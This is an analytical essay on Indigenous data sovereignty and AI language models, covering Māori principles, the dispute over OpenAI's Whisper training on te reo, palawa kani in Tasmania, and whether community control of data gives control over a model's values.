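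## The case for community control of language data

By the time a developer asks an elder to check a model's answers, the model has usually already learned from recordings or text in her language. Advocates of data sovereignty think the developer should ask the community's permission before training the model. This would let a community influence a model even if none of its members rates an answer, because it could refuse to supply the material or set conditions on its use.

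### How data sovereignty differs from copyright, privacy and consent

Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, defines Māori data as any digital or digitisable information "about or from" Māori people, language, culture, resources or environments. The Tertiary Education Commission's *The principles of Māori data sovereignty* reproduces the network's definition of Māori data sovereignty as the inherent rights and interests of Māori in the collection, ownership and application of such data.

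Suppose that in 1994 a local radio station recorded a Māori elder telling a story about her river. Copyright lets someone, probably the station, control copies of the recording for a limited time, but it doesn't cover her vocabulary or grammar. Privacy law protects her as an identifiable person, so it offers little protection for a transcript without her name. Her consent would be enough if the story were only hers, but she may have learned it from relatives who expected her to keep it in the family.

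Hudson (2019), in *Maori Data Sovereignty Implications for Democracy Social Justice*, distinguishes a social licence, which depends on individuals taking part, from a cultural licence, which depends on the group's representatives. Thousands of speakers could each click "I agree" on a recording app without anyone having asked the group.

Indigenous data sovereignty also differs from the "sovereign AI" that many governments now want, because it is partly a claim against the state. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies sell governments "sovereign" data centres and language models. If the New Zealand government ran a te reo model on servers in Wellington, New Zealand would have sovereign AI, but Māori might have no say in it. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and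 colleagues, 2026) explains that Indigenous data sovereignty would place data under the laws of the people it relates to, whichever country holds it. Yew and colleagues date such claims to 1998, when First Nations in Canada began asserting rights to ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP) of their data.

### Te reo as a *taonga*

Much of the argument depends on three Māori words. A *taonga* is a treasured possession, which can be a piece of land or something intangible. *Rangatiratanga* is authority, originally that of a chief. *Kaitiakitanga* is guardianship, and Brown and colleagues explain that, applied to data, it means caring for the data and not simply owning it.

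The first two words appear in the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi. Its second article promised the chiefs *rangatiratanga* over their lands, villages and "o rātou taonga katoa". Te Tai's *Te Mana o te Reo Māori* quotes the Māori scholar Hirini Moko Mead, who translates this phrase as "all their valued customs and possessions".

In 1985 Huirangi Waikerepuru and Ngā Kaiwhakapūmau i te Reo, the Wellington Board of Māori Language, took a claim to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the Treaty. They argued that the Crown was leaving te reo to die. The Tribunal agreed in 1986 that te reo was a *taonga* and that the Crown had to protect it actively. It reasoned that the Treaty used the word "guarantee", and a guarantor has to act when people are losing the thing it guaranteed. "Benign neglect" might have been enough if the Treaty had merely required the Crown to permit Māori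 to keep their language (quoted in Mokai Patea Claims, a 2020 legal submission).

The Tribunal's recommendations generally don't bind the government. Mahelona notes that the Crown carried out the five recommendations in this report to varying degrees. Parliament made te reo an official language in 1987, but *Taonga, rights and interests*, a legal commentary on the Tribunal's later work, still found the language's protections incoherent.

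The 1986 finding supports the data argument less than people sometimes assume. It concerns the Crown's duty to keep te reo alive, and that duty does not obviously allow Māori to stop a foreign company from learning the language. A government could even cite the duty as a reason to spread te reo as widely as possible, including through chat models. To apply the finding to data, advocates have to add that a recording of a *taonga* is itself a *taonga*.

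### Principles and declarations

Te Mana Raraunga takes this further step in its *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018), which base Māori rights in data on the Treaty of Waitangi, the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, and Māori relationships with land, water and the natural world. The table applies the six principles to the elder's radio recording.

| Principle | Meaning | What it might require |
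|---|---|---|
| *Rangatiratanga* (authority) | Māori decide who collects and uses the data | Her iwi can refuse a company that wants to train on the recording |
| *Whakapapa* (relationships) | Data stays connected to the people and places it came from | The file keeps her name, her dialect and who taught her the story |
| *Whanaungatanga* (obligations) | Whoever holds the data answers to the community | The company reports what it built |
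| *Kotahitanga* (collective benefit) | The data serves shared Māori goals | Learners in her district can use the result |
| *Manaakitanga* (reciprocity) | Users treat people with respect and protect their dignity | Nobody clones her voice for an advertisement |
| *Kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) | People look after the data for later generations | The archive preserves it and restricts parts that aren't for everyone |

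According to BIOSCI 738's *Respectful Handling of Data*, the principles also cover reuse, and under them Māori data should be stored in New Zealand whenever possible. A developer who trains a model on a scraped copy of the recording in an American data centre would violate most of these principles without breaking a promise to anyone.

The best-known international principles for community control of data are CARE, which stands for Collective Benefit, Authority to Control, Responsibility and Ethics. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published them in 2019 to complement FAIR, an earlier set of rules for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A researcher could follow FAIR perfectly and still publish recordings that the speakers' families wanted to keep private, so CARE also covers who decides how data is used.

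The Sámi, whose homeland crosses northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, have a newer set of principles called SODA, for Sámi Ownership and Data Access. Brown and colleagues list it among several approaches that Indigenous peoples are developing for themselves. Both SODA and OCAP have "ownership" in their names, while many Māori advocates prefer "guardianship". The choice of word matters because critics find ownership the easiest part of the argument to attack.

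Under Article 13 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, Indigenous peoples have the right to revitalise, use and develop their languages and pass them on, but the article does not mention control. Article 31 gives them the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage and the intellectual property in it. It lists oral traditions and literatures as part of that heritage, but not languages. Advocates of community control therefore need to read the two articles together, which seems reasonable, since it would be odd for a people to control its stories but not the recordings of its members telling them.

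The declaration has wide political support but limited legal force. In 2007, 144 states voted for it, while Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it and later endorsed it (Janke, Wright and Langford, *CultureStrong Platforms*, 2026). Canada has passed a law to implement it, but Australia has not.

### The argument, and whether anyone can own a language

The moral argument doesn't depend on any of these documents. In its simplest form it has four premises:

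1. A people inherits its language collectively.
2. A people may govern its collective heritage.
3. Recordings and texts in the language belong to that heritage.
4. Training a model on them is a use that needs the people's consent.
5. So a developer should not train on them unless the people has agreed.

Many people will object that nobody owns a language. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, agrees, writing in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?* that te reo doesn't belong to any one person or iwi, or to Māori, and that advocates fought for everyone to share it. New Zealanders of every background learn it at school, and they don't think they need permission to say *kia ora*.

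The reply is that governing something doesn't require owning it. A town can forbid the demolition of a medieval church that belongs to somebody else. A community could likewise control access to its archive of recordings while leaving everyone free to speak the language. This answers the objection, but it limits the community's claim to particular recordings and texts rather than every sentence in te reo.

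A harder problem for the first two premises is that English speakers also inherited their language collectively. If inheritance were enough, the people of England could demand that AI companies ask their permission before training on English. Advocates can answer that a claim to control matters more when a people is small, when outsiders suppressed its language, and when a single company could soon produce more text in it than all its speakers together. These are good reasons, but they come from the people's history and vulnerability, so the second premise must rely on those as well as on inheritance.

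The third premise is too broad for te reo. Te Mana Raraunga's definition of Māori data includes a tax notice that a government translator put into Māori and a poem by a Pākehā (European New Zealander) who learned te reo at university. It's hard to see why an iwi should have to approve the use of either. The premise fits Myaamia better. Priests and linguists wrote most of the written record of Myaamia, but Miami speakers supplied the words, and a model has little else to learn from.

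In *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026), Inuit partners in Arctic Canada said that data sovereignty includes language. One of their priorities was proper credit, for instance to an elder who develops a new word in Inuinnaqtun, an endangered Inuit dialect. A Miami citizen who coined a noun for baking soda could likewise ask that a model not present her word as if nobody had made it, without claiming to own the Myaamia language.

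### 1,381 hours of te reo

The main objection to the fourth premise is that much of the material is already on the web, where anyone can read or hear it. Developers could compare a model to a student who learns te reo from radio broadcasts without asking permission. The dispute over Whisper shows why this objection matters.

OpenAI released Whisper, a program that transcribes speech, on 21 September 2022. It had trained the program on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, of which 1,381 hours, or about 0.2 percent, were in te reo Māori. That was more than twice the 505 hours of te reo recordings that, according to Mahelona, Te Hiku Media had collected by 2022 through its Kōrero Māori project.

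Four people from Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project, objected to Whisper in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They complained that the press had covered artists' copyright disputes with AI companies but largely ignored Whisper. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post of the same title, quotes their main questions about Whisper and FLEURS, a set of recordings for testing speech programs. They asked where the developers got their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to build something from it and release the result for anyone to use.

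The questions soon reached Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a user called mmitchell proposed that the people responsible for Whisper work with Māori on how they could use the data, and retrain the model without te reo. Sanchit Gandhi, a Hugging Face maintainer, replied that only OpenAI could retrain the model, because it had scraped the audio from the web and kept the dataset private. He suggested a setting that would stop Whisper from choosing Māori as the language of a transcript. The setting would block Māori transcripts but leave in place whatever the model had learned from the 1,381 hours of audio.

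Gandhi also explained that FLEURS came from native speakers reading translated sentences aloud, and that OpenAI had used it to test Whisper, not to train it. That partly answered the authors about FLEURS. Mahelona replied that the authors wanted to know what the training data was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it, and weren't asking for access to it.

Nobody from OpenAI answered in that discussion, and the company didn't respond when Chandran (2023) asked for comment for *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*. The article instead quotes a general statement from OpenAI's website about working with industry leaders and policymakers on trustworthy AI. OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered the Papa Reo questions publicly since then.

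OpenAI hasn't published its sources, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the 1,381 hours came from iwi radio, parliament or people's home videos, or whether all of it was te reo. The Waikato researchers found that much of the supposedly Māori web text they examined wasn't Māori. Someone who rejects the argument for data sovereignty could still think people deserve to know whether a company trained a product on a relative's voice.

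In a paper for Wikimedia Australia, Janke and colleagues compare Indigenous knowledge online to a shell on a beach, which looks free to take but is still connected to a place and its people. The comparison is imperfect because taking a shell removes it from the beach, while an elder's recording stays in the archive after a developer copies it. Any harm must therefore come from what happens after the recording is copied.

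The comparison with a student fails because a company gains a product that it can offer to millions of people, and that product may spread one form of the language at the expense of others. A student of te reo becomes one more speaker and usually learns from people who can correct her. The elder who spoke on local radio in 1994 agreed to let neighbours and learners hear her, but she could not have agreed to a use that nobody had imagined. Public access is therefore poor evidence of consent to training, although it counts for something when material was meant for the widest possible audience, such as an online dictionary.

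### When Māori disagree

Te Hiku objected to Whisper but not to speech recognition itself. It has built its own for te reo, and has turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. "Ultimately, it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori," Peter-Lucas Jones told Chandran. In IRL's *Lend Me Your Voice*, Mahelona, who is Hawaiian, calls speech recognition "just a tool"; on this view, what matters is who controls it.

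Taiuru disagrees. In the same post where he says nobody owns te reo, he calls voice recognition and automatic translation of it "colonisation and commercialisation no matter if by Māori or by tauiwi", meaning non-Māori. He retells a story in which Māui wants his aunt Hine-Roriki to call the wind so that he can win a race. When she refuses, he traps her voice in a calabash, uses it to call the wind himself, and never gives it back. Taiuru believes that a voice has a life force and a spirit, and that once somebody has recorded it, the speaker can't get it back or control what others do with it.

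In the post, which cites New Zealand's 2018 budget, Taiuru also attacks Māori businesses. He writes that Māori are perhaps the biggest culprits, and gives the example of an online dictionary that charges its users. He praises Te Hiku's work but points out that the organisation had a conflict of interest when it criticised Lionbridge, a translation company that was also collecting te reo data. He expects interpreters and native speakers to lose the most from automation.

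Taiuru's position isn't entirely consistent, since he calls automatic translation colonisation but also writes that no one can colonise te reo and its data. By 2023 he sounded closer to Te Hiku, telling Chandran that data is "like our land and natural resources" and that Indigenous peoples without sovereignty over it would "simply be re-colonised". But the objection in the Māui story doesn't depend on the rest of the post. If the wrong is taking a voice out of its owner's control, a Māori company with an iwi's approval could commit it too.

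Disagreement of this kind doesn't refute the second premise. New Zealanders disagree about taxes, and their parliament still sets them. But parliament has elections and a procedure for settling disagreements, whereas no single body can bind all Māori on the use of te reo. Collective control needs a procedure like this, and it must also allow for people like Taiuru, who might refuse to have their own voices in a model whatever their iwi decides. Collective consent should therefore be required in addition to individual consent.

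Recent Māori advocacy has moved toward Māori physically holding their own data. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports on a workshop that the technologist Amber Craig gave at the Indigenous Tech Summit in late November. Craig describes data as a living *taonga* that people should look after, not own. She compares AI companies' use of it to the surveying and taking of Māori land, and warns that they will sell Māori knowledge back to Māori. She wants Papawai Marae, a meeting place in the Wairarapa region, to recover data about its land and water and host it on that land. Brown and colleagues found a more basic obstacle to governing Māori data, which is that universities can't track the Māori research data they hold and so don't know how much there is.

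### What learners lose, and who can say yes

Learners bear many of the drawbacks of community control. A Māori teenager in London with no speakers nearby might get more practice from a chat model than from anyone she knows. Jones himself told Chandran that generative AI "can absolutely assist" with revitalising Indigenous languages. If communities withhold their best recordings, the models available to such learners will be worse.

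Advocates rightly reply that asking for consent isn't the same as refusing it, but a right to consent means little without a right to refuse, and some groups will refuse, as Kowethas an Yeth Kernewek has for Cornish. Refusal may also fail. A developer who respects it can still train on old Bibles and machine translations, which may produce a model that writes the language badly rather than not at all. To respect the refusal fully, the developer would also have to stop the model from answering in the language, much as Gandhi suggested for Whisper. Few communities have asked for that, and the teenager might reasonably object.

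It is up to Māori to weigh her objection, because she belongs to the people whose heritage this is. An AI company that cites her needs but ignores the rest of the community is choosing the member whose interests match its own.

It's also often unclear who could give consent. A recording may involve the speaker, her family, her hapū (a group of related families within an iwi), the iwi and the station. Brown and colleagues recommend recognising authority "at appropriate scales", but don't say which scale suits which recording. In the United States, as the Native American engineer Michael Running Wolf told Chandran, recognised tribes can restrict data collection on their reservations but not outside them, and companies have no legal duty to pay communities for their data or give them access to it.

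This uncertainty makes it hard for a company that wants to do the right thing. If it needed everyone's agreement, any faction could veto any use. A more workable rule would require permission from the people on the recording, or their families, and from a body they recognise. The company could then leave out material for which it can't find either. But not knowing whom to ask doesn't give a company permission, least of all when it has hidden where the data came from. OpenAI could work with Iceland on Icelandic because there was a government to deal with. For te reo, it could at least have begun with Te Hiku, which had publicly asked it three questions.

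### palawa kani

All four premises are harder to defend in Tasmania. British colonisation killed so many Aboriginal Tasmanians that no original language survived whole. Since the early 1990s, the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre, a community organisation, has built up a revived language called palawa kani, which it writes without capitals. The name means "Tasmanian Aborigines speak".

The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre's *About palawa kani, the language of Tasmanian Aborigines* describes how the language was reconstructed. Tasmania may have had between eight and 16 Aboriginal languages, and more than twenty Europeans wrote down words from them in their own spelling. Workers in the language programme collect every recorded version of a word, write out the possible pronunciations in a phonetic alphabet, and work out the most likely original sound, giving more weight to the more reliable recorders.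 They check the meaning in a similar way, and draw on more than two hundred words, phrases and bits of song that Aboriginal families remembered into the 20th century. Since no single language had enough records, participants in community workshops in 1993 and 1994 agreed to combine the languages.

The translations in the old lists can be seriously wrong. People sometimes use *yah! tahwattya* as a greeting because a colonial surgeon, Joseph Milligan, translated it that way. *Yah* does mean "hello", but the Centre compared his five spellings of the second word and concluded that it meant catarrh. Milligan recorded it at a settlement where Aboriginal people were dying of introduced diseases, and the speaker was probably telling him that they felt ill.

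The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre's rules are among the strictest for any language. Under its *Policy and Protocol for Use of palawa kani Aboriginal Language* (2019), anyone may use the place names, and Tasmanian Aboriginal people need no permission to use the language for their own purposes. Everyone else has to apply, stating the purpose and audience. Dictionaries and materials for learning the full language stay within the community. In its *palawa kani FAQ Sheet Guide* (2025), Aboriginal Education Services still told state schools to ask before using the language to name even a garden or a team.

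In July 2012 the Centre asked the Wikimedia Foundation to remove the English Wikipedia article on palawa kani. According to Computerworld's *Monkey selfie, aboriginal language among Wikipedia copyright takedown requests*, the foundation understood this as a claim of copyright over the whole language and refused. It replied that nobody can use copyright to stop others from speaking or discussing a language, and that accepting the claim would have chilled free speech and harmed research and education.

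The Centre confirms that its request failed, but describes its complaint differently. Annie Reynolds, who coordinates the language programme, told Global Voices that most of the article was incorrect and that some of it came without permission from materials the programme had shared within the community (*The Internet Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Revitalizing Tasmania's Aboriginal Language*, 2017). She said the language should not be available to the general public until Aboriginal people were "familiar and competent with it".

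Wikimedia was right about copyright in a language, and an encyclopedia has good reason to describe one. But Wikimedia's answer doesn't address Reynolds's reason for waiting, which is about who gets to use the language first. That reason applies more strongly to a chat model than to an encyclopedia article. If a model could chat in palawa kani before most Aboriginal Tasmanians could, they might learn the model's usage as the standard. This is a good argument for letting the Centre keep its dictionaries out of training data, at least for some years. It is a weaker argument for controlling the colonial word lists, which have been in libraries for generations and which other Aboriginal Tasmanians may want to use.

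The Tasmanian Government's *Aboriginal and Dual Naming Policy* once treated the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre as "the recognised representative Aboriginal language organisation" for naming places. When the state reviewed the policy, all ten respondents to a question about languages wanted names from other Tasmanian languages as well as palawa kani, according to the Tasmanian Department of Premier and Cabinet's *Issue 4*. One submission called palawa kani place names offensive because they followed "a western linguistic construct". The responses were less independent than their number suggests. According to the department, four of the six Aboriginal organisations that made submissions to the review largely backed or repeated one alliance's comments, and the Centre made no submission.

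The state then let other Aboriginal groups propose names. Rodney Dillon, co-chair of that alliance, said in SBS News' *'We've seen disrespect and ignorance'* that Aboriginal people live in different areas and "we're not all under palawa kani". The Centre stopped offering words for new place names. It had argued in the Tasmanian Times that the local organisations had "no local language and no language research background", and that it already used the original word for a place wherever one survived.

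The Centre seems to have the better case on the linguistic evidence, since a list of words isn't a language and the Centre's method catches errors like Milligan's. But being the most competent judge of old spellings doesn't make it the representative of every Aboriginal Tasmanian. A developer with the Centre's permission would have good material and the consent of the people who rebuilt the language, but not the consent of everyone whose ancestors' words are in it. A developer who avoided the Centre and trained on the old word lists could end up with a model that repeats their errors, such as greeting people with words that mean it has a cough.

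## Whether control of the data gives control of the values

Even if the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma could stop any company from using a Myaamia text or recording without its permission, it might still have little say over how a chat model answers a tribal citizen who asks whether to coin a word for baking soda. Developers make many decisions that shape such an answer, and only some involve Myaamia text.

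### What a community can decide at each step

Before pretraining, a community that controls its data can withhold its text or set conditions for including it. It could, for instance, supply recordings from several families so that the model learns more than one way of speaking. This control gives the community a lot of influence over the model's usage norms, because the model has few other places to learn the words. The community has much less influence over the model's moral outlook, which probably carries over mostly from English and other large languages.

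A community that permits pretraining on its data also can't easily limit how the model uses that data afterwards. Jared Coleman is a computer scientist who works on Owens Valley Paiute, a critically endangered language of eastern California. He writes on the Kubishi Research Group's website that his tribe prohibits telling some traditional stories outside winter. If a company pretrained a model on those stories, the model could retell them in July, and the tribe would have no practical way to remove them from the model.

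A community could probably achieve the most with the least text by writing sample replies for developers to use in fine-tuning. One reply might offer the cook a well-formed noun, tell her that it is a new proposal and encourage her to try it on her relatives. But refusing to write them achieves almost nothing, because a developer can write its own replies in English or translate them by machine, as the Waikato researchers did. Even if the community owns its examples, it still needs the developer to use them.

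Preference data has the same weakness. A community can choose the raters and own their ratings, but the developer decides which answers the raters compare, how much their ratings count relative to English ones, and how much tuning exaggerates the majority preference. Cornish speakers could own every rating of *penn* and *pedn* and still get a model that writes *penn* 98 percent of the time.

Developers also give models written instructions to read before they answer. In *ELR-1000*, Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues (2025) tested how much these help. They had six models translate recipes from ten Indian languages into English, first without help and then with background on the communities, sample translations and guidelines for preserving cultural details. All the models improved. Mistral's output went from nonsense, scoring 1 out of 5, to usable translations scoring 4 or more. But even with this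 help, Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned a chopping board, which these kitchens almost never have. The test used only three recipes per language, AI judges did most of the scoring, and several of the models now have successors.

A community can write instructions for a model without owning any data. Its language committee could put its views on new words or funeral prayers on a single page, in English, and anyone who runs a chat service on a company's model can usually add that page to the model's instructions. The company's own rules would still take priority, and its next model might follow the page less closely.

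Controlling the data gives a community the most control over a model's answers when the model is used with retrieval, in which a program looks up passages in chosen documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The community can keep the documents on its own server, correct a page overnight, and withhold the winter stories in spring. But retrieval only helps if the model can process the language of the documents, and most of the small models in the Waikato study gave useless answers even when given a Māori document. If the documents don't discuss whether new words are worth coining, the model's answer to that question will reflect the outlook it learned in training.

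Finally, a community has a say in who may use the finished model only if it owns the model or has a contract with the owner. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (Pine, 2026), a guide from British Columbia's First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project, reports that Meta built synthetic voices for four Indigenous languages of Canada from recordings it had scraped from a religious publisher, apparently against the publisher's terms. Meta then released the models without the speakers' knowledge or permission. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall every copy.

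### Neither sufficient nor strictly necessary

Controlling the data is not enough to control the values. A community could own everything ever written in its language, license it on excellent terms, and still get a model with an English outlook, because the developer controls most of the steps that shape it.

A community would have far too little text to train its own model from scratch, as an advocate of data sovereignty might suggest. The recipes in the ELR-1000 collection total about 214,000 words across all ten languages, about a millionth of the text used to train Talkie, the model of pre-1930 English. The community would have to adapt somebody else's pretrained model, which would already have an outlook from its earlier training. Te Manawahoukura's *When Artificial Intelligence meets Ancestral Intelligence*, from a Māori research centre, calls access to the tools and sovereignty over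 the data "distinct issues", and notes that Māori control neither the tools nor the knowledge that AI companies store.

Control of the data is not strictly necessary either. A developer could ask Miami citizens what its model should say about new words and put their answers into the model's instructions without ever receiving a Myaamia text. Something similar has happened with pronunciation. Tukaki (2026) reported in *#tereo* that Google announced a voice for its Maps app in July 2026 that says Māori place names more accurately. According to Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand*, the company used publicly available data from the New Zealand Geographic Board and worked with experts from Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the Māori Language Commission. The commission could improve how the voice says "Whangārei" without owning the list of names.

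Google could also have ignored the commission. The best reason for a community to want control of its data is still that it gives the community leverage over a developer. If a developer wants data that the community can refuse to provide, the community can ask for a say over ratings, instructions and release in return. The engineer Michael Running Wolf told ILR Today (2026) that there is "huge interest" in Indigenous data "simply because it's unpoisoned by those language models". As models produce more of the text on the web, text known to come from people should become more valuable.

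This bargaining power varies widely. A company that wants to sell a te reo tutor has a reason to negotiate with Māori, but companies have little commercial reason to negotiate over a language with five speakers, and may accept a model that writes it badly.

### If a community withholds its text

A community may have little control over the values a model learns in its language, whether or not it shares its text. Suppose outsiders have put 800,000 words of the language online, mostly scripture and old word lists, and the community holds another 200,000. If the community withholds its text, a model will learn the language entirely from outsiders' text. If it shares everything, outsiders' text will still make up 80 percent of the total, unless the developer gives the community's text extra weight. Sharing could still improve the model's usage, which might otherwise resemble a missionary's.

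Some Māori leaders think it is too late to withhold te reo. In September 2025, Ngahiwi Apanui, who heads the Māori Language Commission, told Te Ao Māori News' *Te Wiki o Te Reo Māori* that he tells people who fear AI "kua oma kē te hōiho" ("the horse has already bolted"), because AI had already begun translating Māori. In the same article, Karaitiana Taiuru said of technology companies that "they've got our language already".

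They are right about standard te reo, which current chat models write fluently. But companies still can't access much of the language's variety. An IEEE Spectrum article of May 2026, reposted by Telkom University (2026), describes ChatGPT's te reo as the standardised form used in schools and on national television. An iwi with unpublished recordings of its own dialect can still withhold them. The remark fits Owens Valley Paiute even less well, since almost no data in it is publicly available. Withholding data works best for languages with hardly any text online, and the dilemma is worst for those in between, such as Wampanoag.

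Beginners can't see the errors in a model's writing. This is a risk if a community accepts that models will write its language badly, even though obvious errors might be safer than fluent mistakes because they would put people on guard. Pine describes AI-generated vocabulary books for Indigenous languages that people have sold through Amazon, full of false information and credited to authors who don't exist. A beginner who buys one has no way to tell that the information is false.

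Sharing selectively seems better. A community could release a dictionary and a grammar, which help a model avoid invented words, and withhold stories, prayers and recordings of named people. Pine suggests that communities consider restricting public access to "some or all" of their data, publish terms of use and use tools that block scraping. But this would mainly improve how the model uses the language, and it might still tell the cook, in correct Myaamia, that a new word is hardly worth the trouble.

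A community could also ask developers to stop a model from writing in its language. The model would answer requests in the language by saying, in English, that the community has asked it not to write the language, and would point to the community's own classes or dictionary. Of these options, only this one restricts a model's output rather than its training data. The restriction could also be partial, allowing a model to quote an approved dictionary but not compose new sentences.

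Pine comes close to this request by asking companies how they prevent the release of models that perform badly in Indigenous languages. Disabling a language would also be technically awkward, because a model can't decline to write a language it fails to recognise. GPT-4o identified only 13.5 percent of Comanche phrases without help. Newer models would do better, but might still confuse Cornish with Breton. Anyone who has downloaded a model could also remove the restriction.

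Disabling a language looks reasonable if a body that most of the community recognises asks for it and the developer can't find anyone able to check the output. It would be hard to justify for te reo, because it would take a tool away from learners whose own leaders are divided. In either case, even a community that refuses completely needs the agreement of a developer that doesn't answer to it.

### What communities and researchers have built

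Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster whose staff objected to OpenAI's Whisper, has built the best-known alternative. MIT Technology Review reports that Te Hiku collected 310 hours of recorded sentences from about 2,500 people in ten days. Contributors kept ownership of their recordings and entrusted them to Te Hiku as guardian. Te Hiku used the recordings to adapt an open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation, and its speech recognition has since reached 92 percent accuracy for te reo and 82 percent for bilingual speech. It has also made a synthetic voice and a pronunciation practice app, Rongo. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says the app is meant to "restore the native sound of the language".

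Te Hiku released its speech recognition model under its own Kaitiakitanga License, which permits use of the data only for the benefit of Māori. In 2022, Mahelona listed the licence among Te Hiku's achievements and said it was gaining global recognition. With these tools, Te Hiku can decide which pronunciations count as correct, which gives it real control over a norm of usage. But a speech recogniser doesn't give advice, so its makers have to settle few questions of moral outlook.

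Te Hiku's synthetic voice speaks a northern dialect. The University of Waikato's *A new reo Maori AI Voice* raises the question of what would happen if the iwi of Waikato or Maniapoto wanted a voice of their own. Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the university, and his student Kingsley Eng have since built one. They recorded Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher, reading books and then a list of sentences that included very rare words. The final set lasted 7 hours and 45 minutes, although developers often want hundreds of hours. The IEEE Spectrum article reports a word error rate of 6.78 percent, a standard measure of how often listeners or a transcription program get the voice's words wrong. When 68 fluent speakers tried to tell the voice from recordings of Katipa, they were right 65 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

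Google paid for much of this work with an unsolicited gift, according to the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025). Google attached no conditions and claimed no ownership, so a community project can apparently take a large company's money without giving up control, at least when the company offers it on these terms.

Whether to release the voice is still undecided. In February 2026, *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led 'sovereign AI'* (Eley, 2026) described it as nearing public release. By May, Keegan was instead discussing guardianship with Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, the three iwi to which Katipa belongs. Under ordinary intellectual property law the voice is Katipa's, but Keegan says that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective. The software can run offline, so the iwi could eventually hold the whole system, but for its first year the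 system depends on hosting and computing power that a Wellington company donated.

The FLAIR project (First Languages AI Reality) is at an earlier stage. Simon Fraser University's *FLAIR project at SFU harnesses AI to revive Indigenous languages* (2026) reports that Michael and Caroline Running Wolf, who lead it, are working with the Gwich'in and Kwakwaka'wakw in Canada, the Makah in Washington State and the Yawanawá in Brazil. Community members first develop a language curriculum and then curate recordings with matching text. The project trains speech models only after that. Transcribing one hour of audio by hand can take up to 40 hours, so a working model could save experts a lot of time.

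Michael Running Wolf told CBC (2024) that the FLAIR team was working with lawyers on contracts to ensure that the data stays with each community, while Mila's *First Languages AI Reality* promises to share the tools openly. This division seems sensible because a community can reuse the software without hearing recordings of another community's elders.

Contributors to ELR-1000 gave up more control. Karya, an Indian organisation that offers paid digital work, collected 1,060 recipes written by 368 women and 26 men, mostly through a phone app designed for people with little digital experience. It asked each person for informed consent and paid $8.68 per recipe, and a native speaker in each area checked the results. The researchers then released the collection under the Karya Public License. In Hudson's terms, individual consent is a social licence, not a cultural one, and once the recipes were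 online, the contributors had to rely on the Karya licence to limit their use.

*LLM-Assisted Rule Based Machine Translation for Low/No-Resource Languages* (Coleman, Krishnamachari and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach to translating into Owens Valley Paiute and uses the language model only for English. A model from OpenAI splits an English sentence into very simple ones, such as "a bird will migrate". A separate program then forms the Paiute sentence from hand-written rules. One rule adds *-ii* to the subject if it is near the speaker and *-uu* if it is distant. Finally, the model turns an English description of the result back into an English sentence, so the user can see what the translation lost.

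The part that turns Paiute into English translated 98 of 100 randomly built sentences accurately. The vocabulary fits on one page, and when the program lacks a word, it keeps the English one in brackets rather than inventing a Paiute one. It had no verb for "migrate", so it attached the Paiute ending to the English word and wrote *[migrate]-wei tsiipa-uu*. A Myaamia version would give the cook "baking soda" in brackets and leave it to Miami people to supply the Myaamia word.

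The people who write the translator's rules have complete control over its grammar, which tuning can't change. But this approach limits the translator to short sentences and loses most adjectives and other detail. The translator can't hold a conversation or give advice, so the question of its moral outlook doesn't arise.

Of these examples, Oriwa comes closest to a community's own chat model. The graphic designer Lee Palamo, a beginner in te reo, named it after her grandmother. She told Te Ao Māori News that she wanted learners to be able to talk aloud without feeling judged. A relative from her iwi, Ngāti Awa, advises her on culture, and 20 people tried Oriwa at a workshop in Whakatāne and gave feedback. They influence Oriwa by testing and correcting what it says, not by owning its training data. If Oriwa runs on a large company's model, as small projects usually do, the company still controls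 much of Oriwa's behavior.

### What the 2026 proposals would add

Most of the governance proposals of 2026 would help communities assess AI or manage their own data, without giving them power over a developer's model. Taiuru's framework, *He Tangata, He Karetao, He Ātārangi*, is a way for Māori to judge whether a system fits *tikanga*, or Māori custom, and whether Māori keep authority over their knowledge, according to Waatea News' *#tech* (2026), an article that its publisher openly generated with AI. An iwi could use the framework to reject a bad product, but would need the developer's help to find out how the product was trained. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* describes another framework, from iwi leaders, that aims to make people aware that they should be asked for consent before their data goes into AI.

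UNESCO is supporting data commons, in which a community decides collectively who may use its data. These could answer the difficult question of who can consent on a people's behalf. UNESCO's current project, with Microsoft and a New York research group, is modest. According to The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*, it will choose five or six Indigenous-led teams and give them six months of workshops and mentoring to help them write stronger funding proposals. It won't create any data commons itself. A UNESCO director, Guilherme Canela de Souza Godoi, said in the announcement that communities must be able to "govern and benefit from their own data".

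Pine's guide goes further. It calls for communities to own models as well as data entirely, and for companies to keep seeking consent throughout a project, including before release. United Nations University's *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* (2026) likewise presents a call for Indigenous authority over how AI systems are developed and used. These proposals address the decisions that shape a model's values, but companies are free to ignore them.

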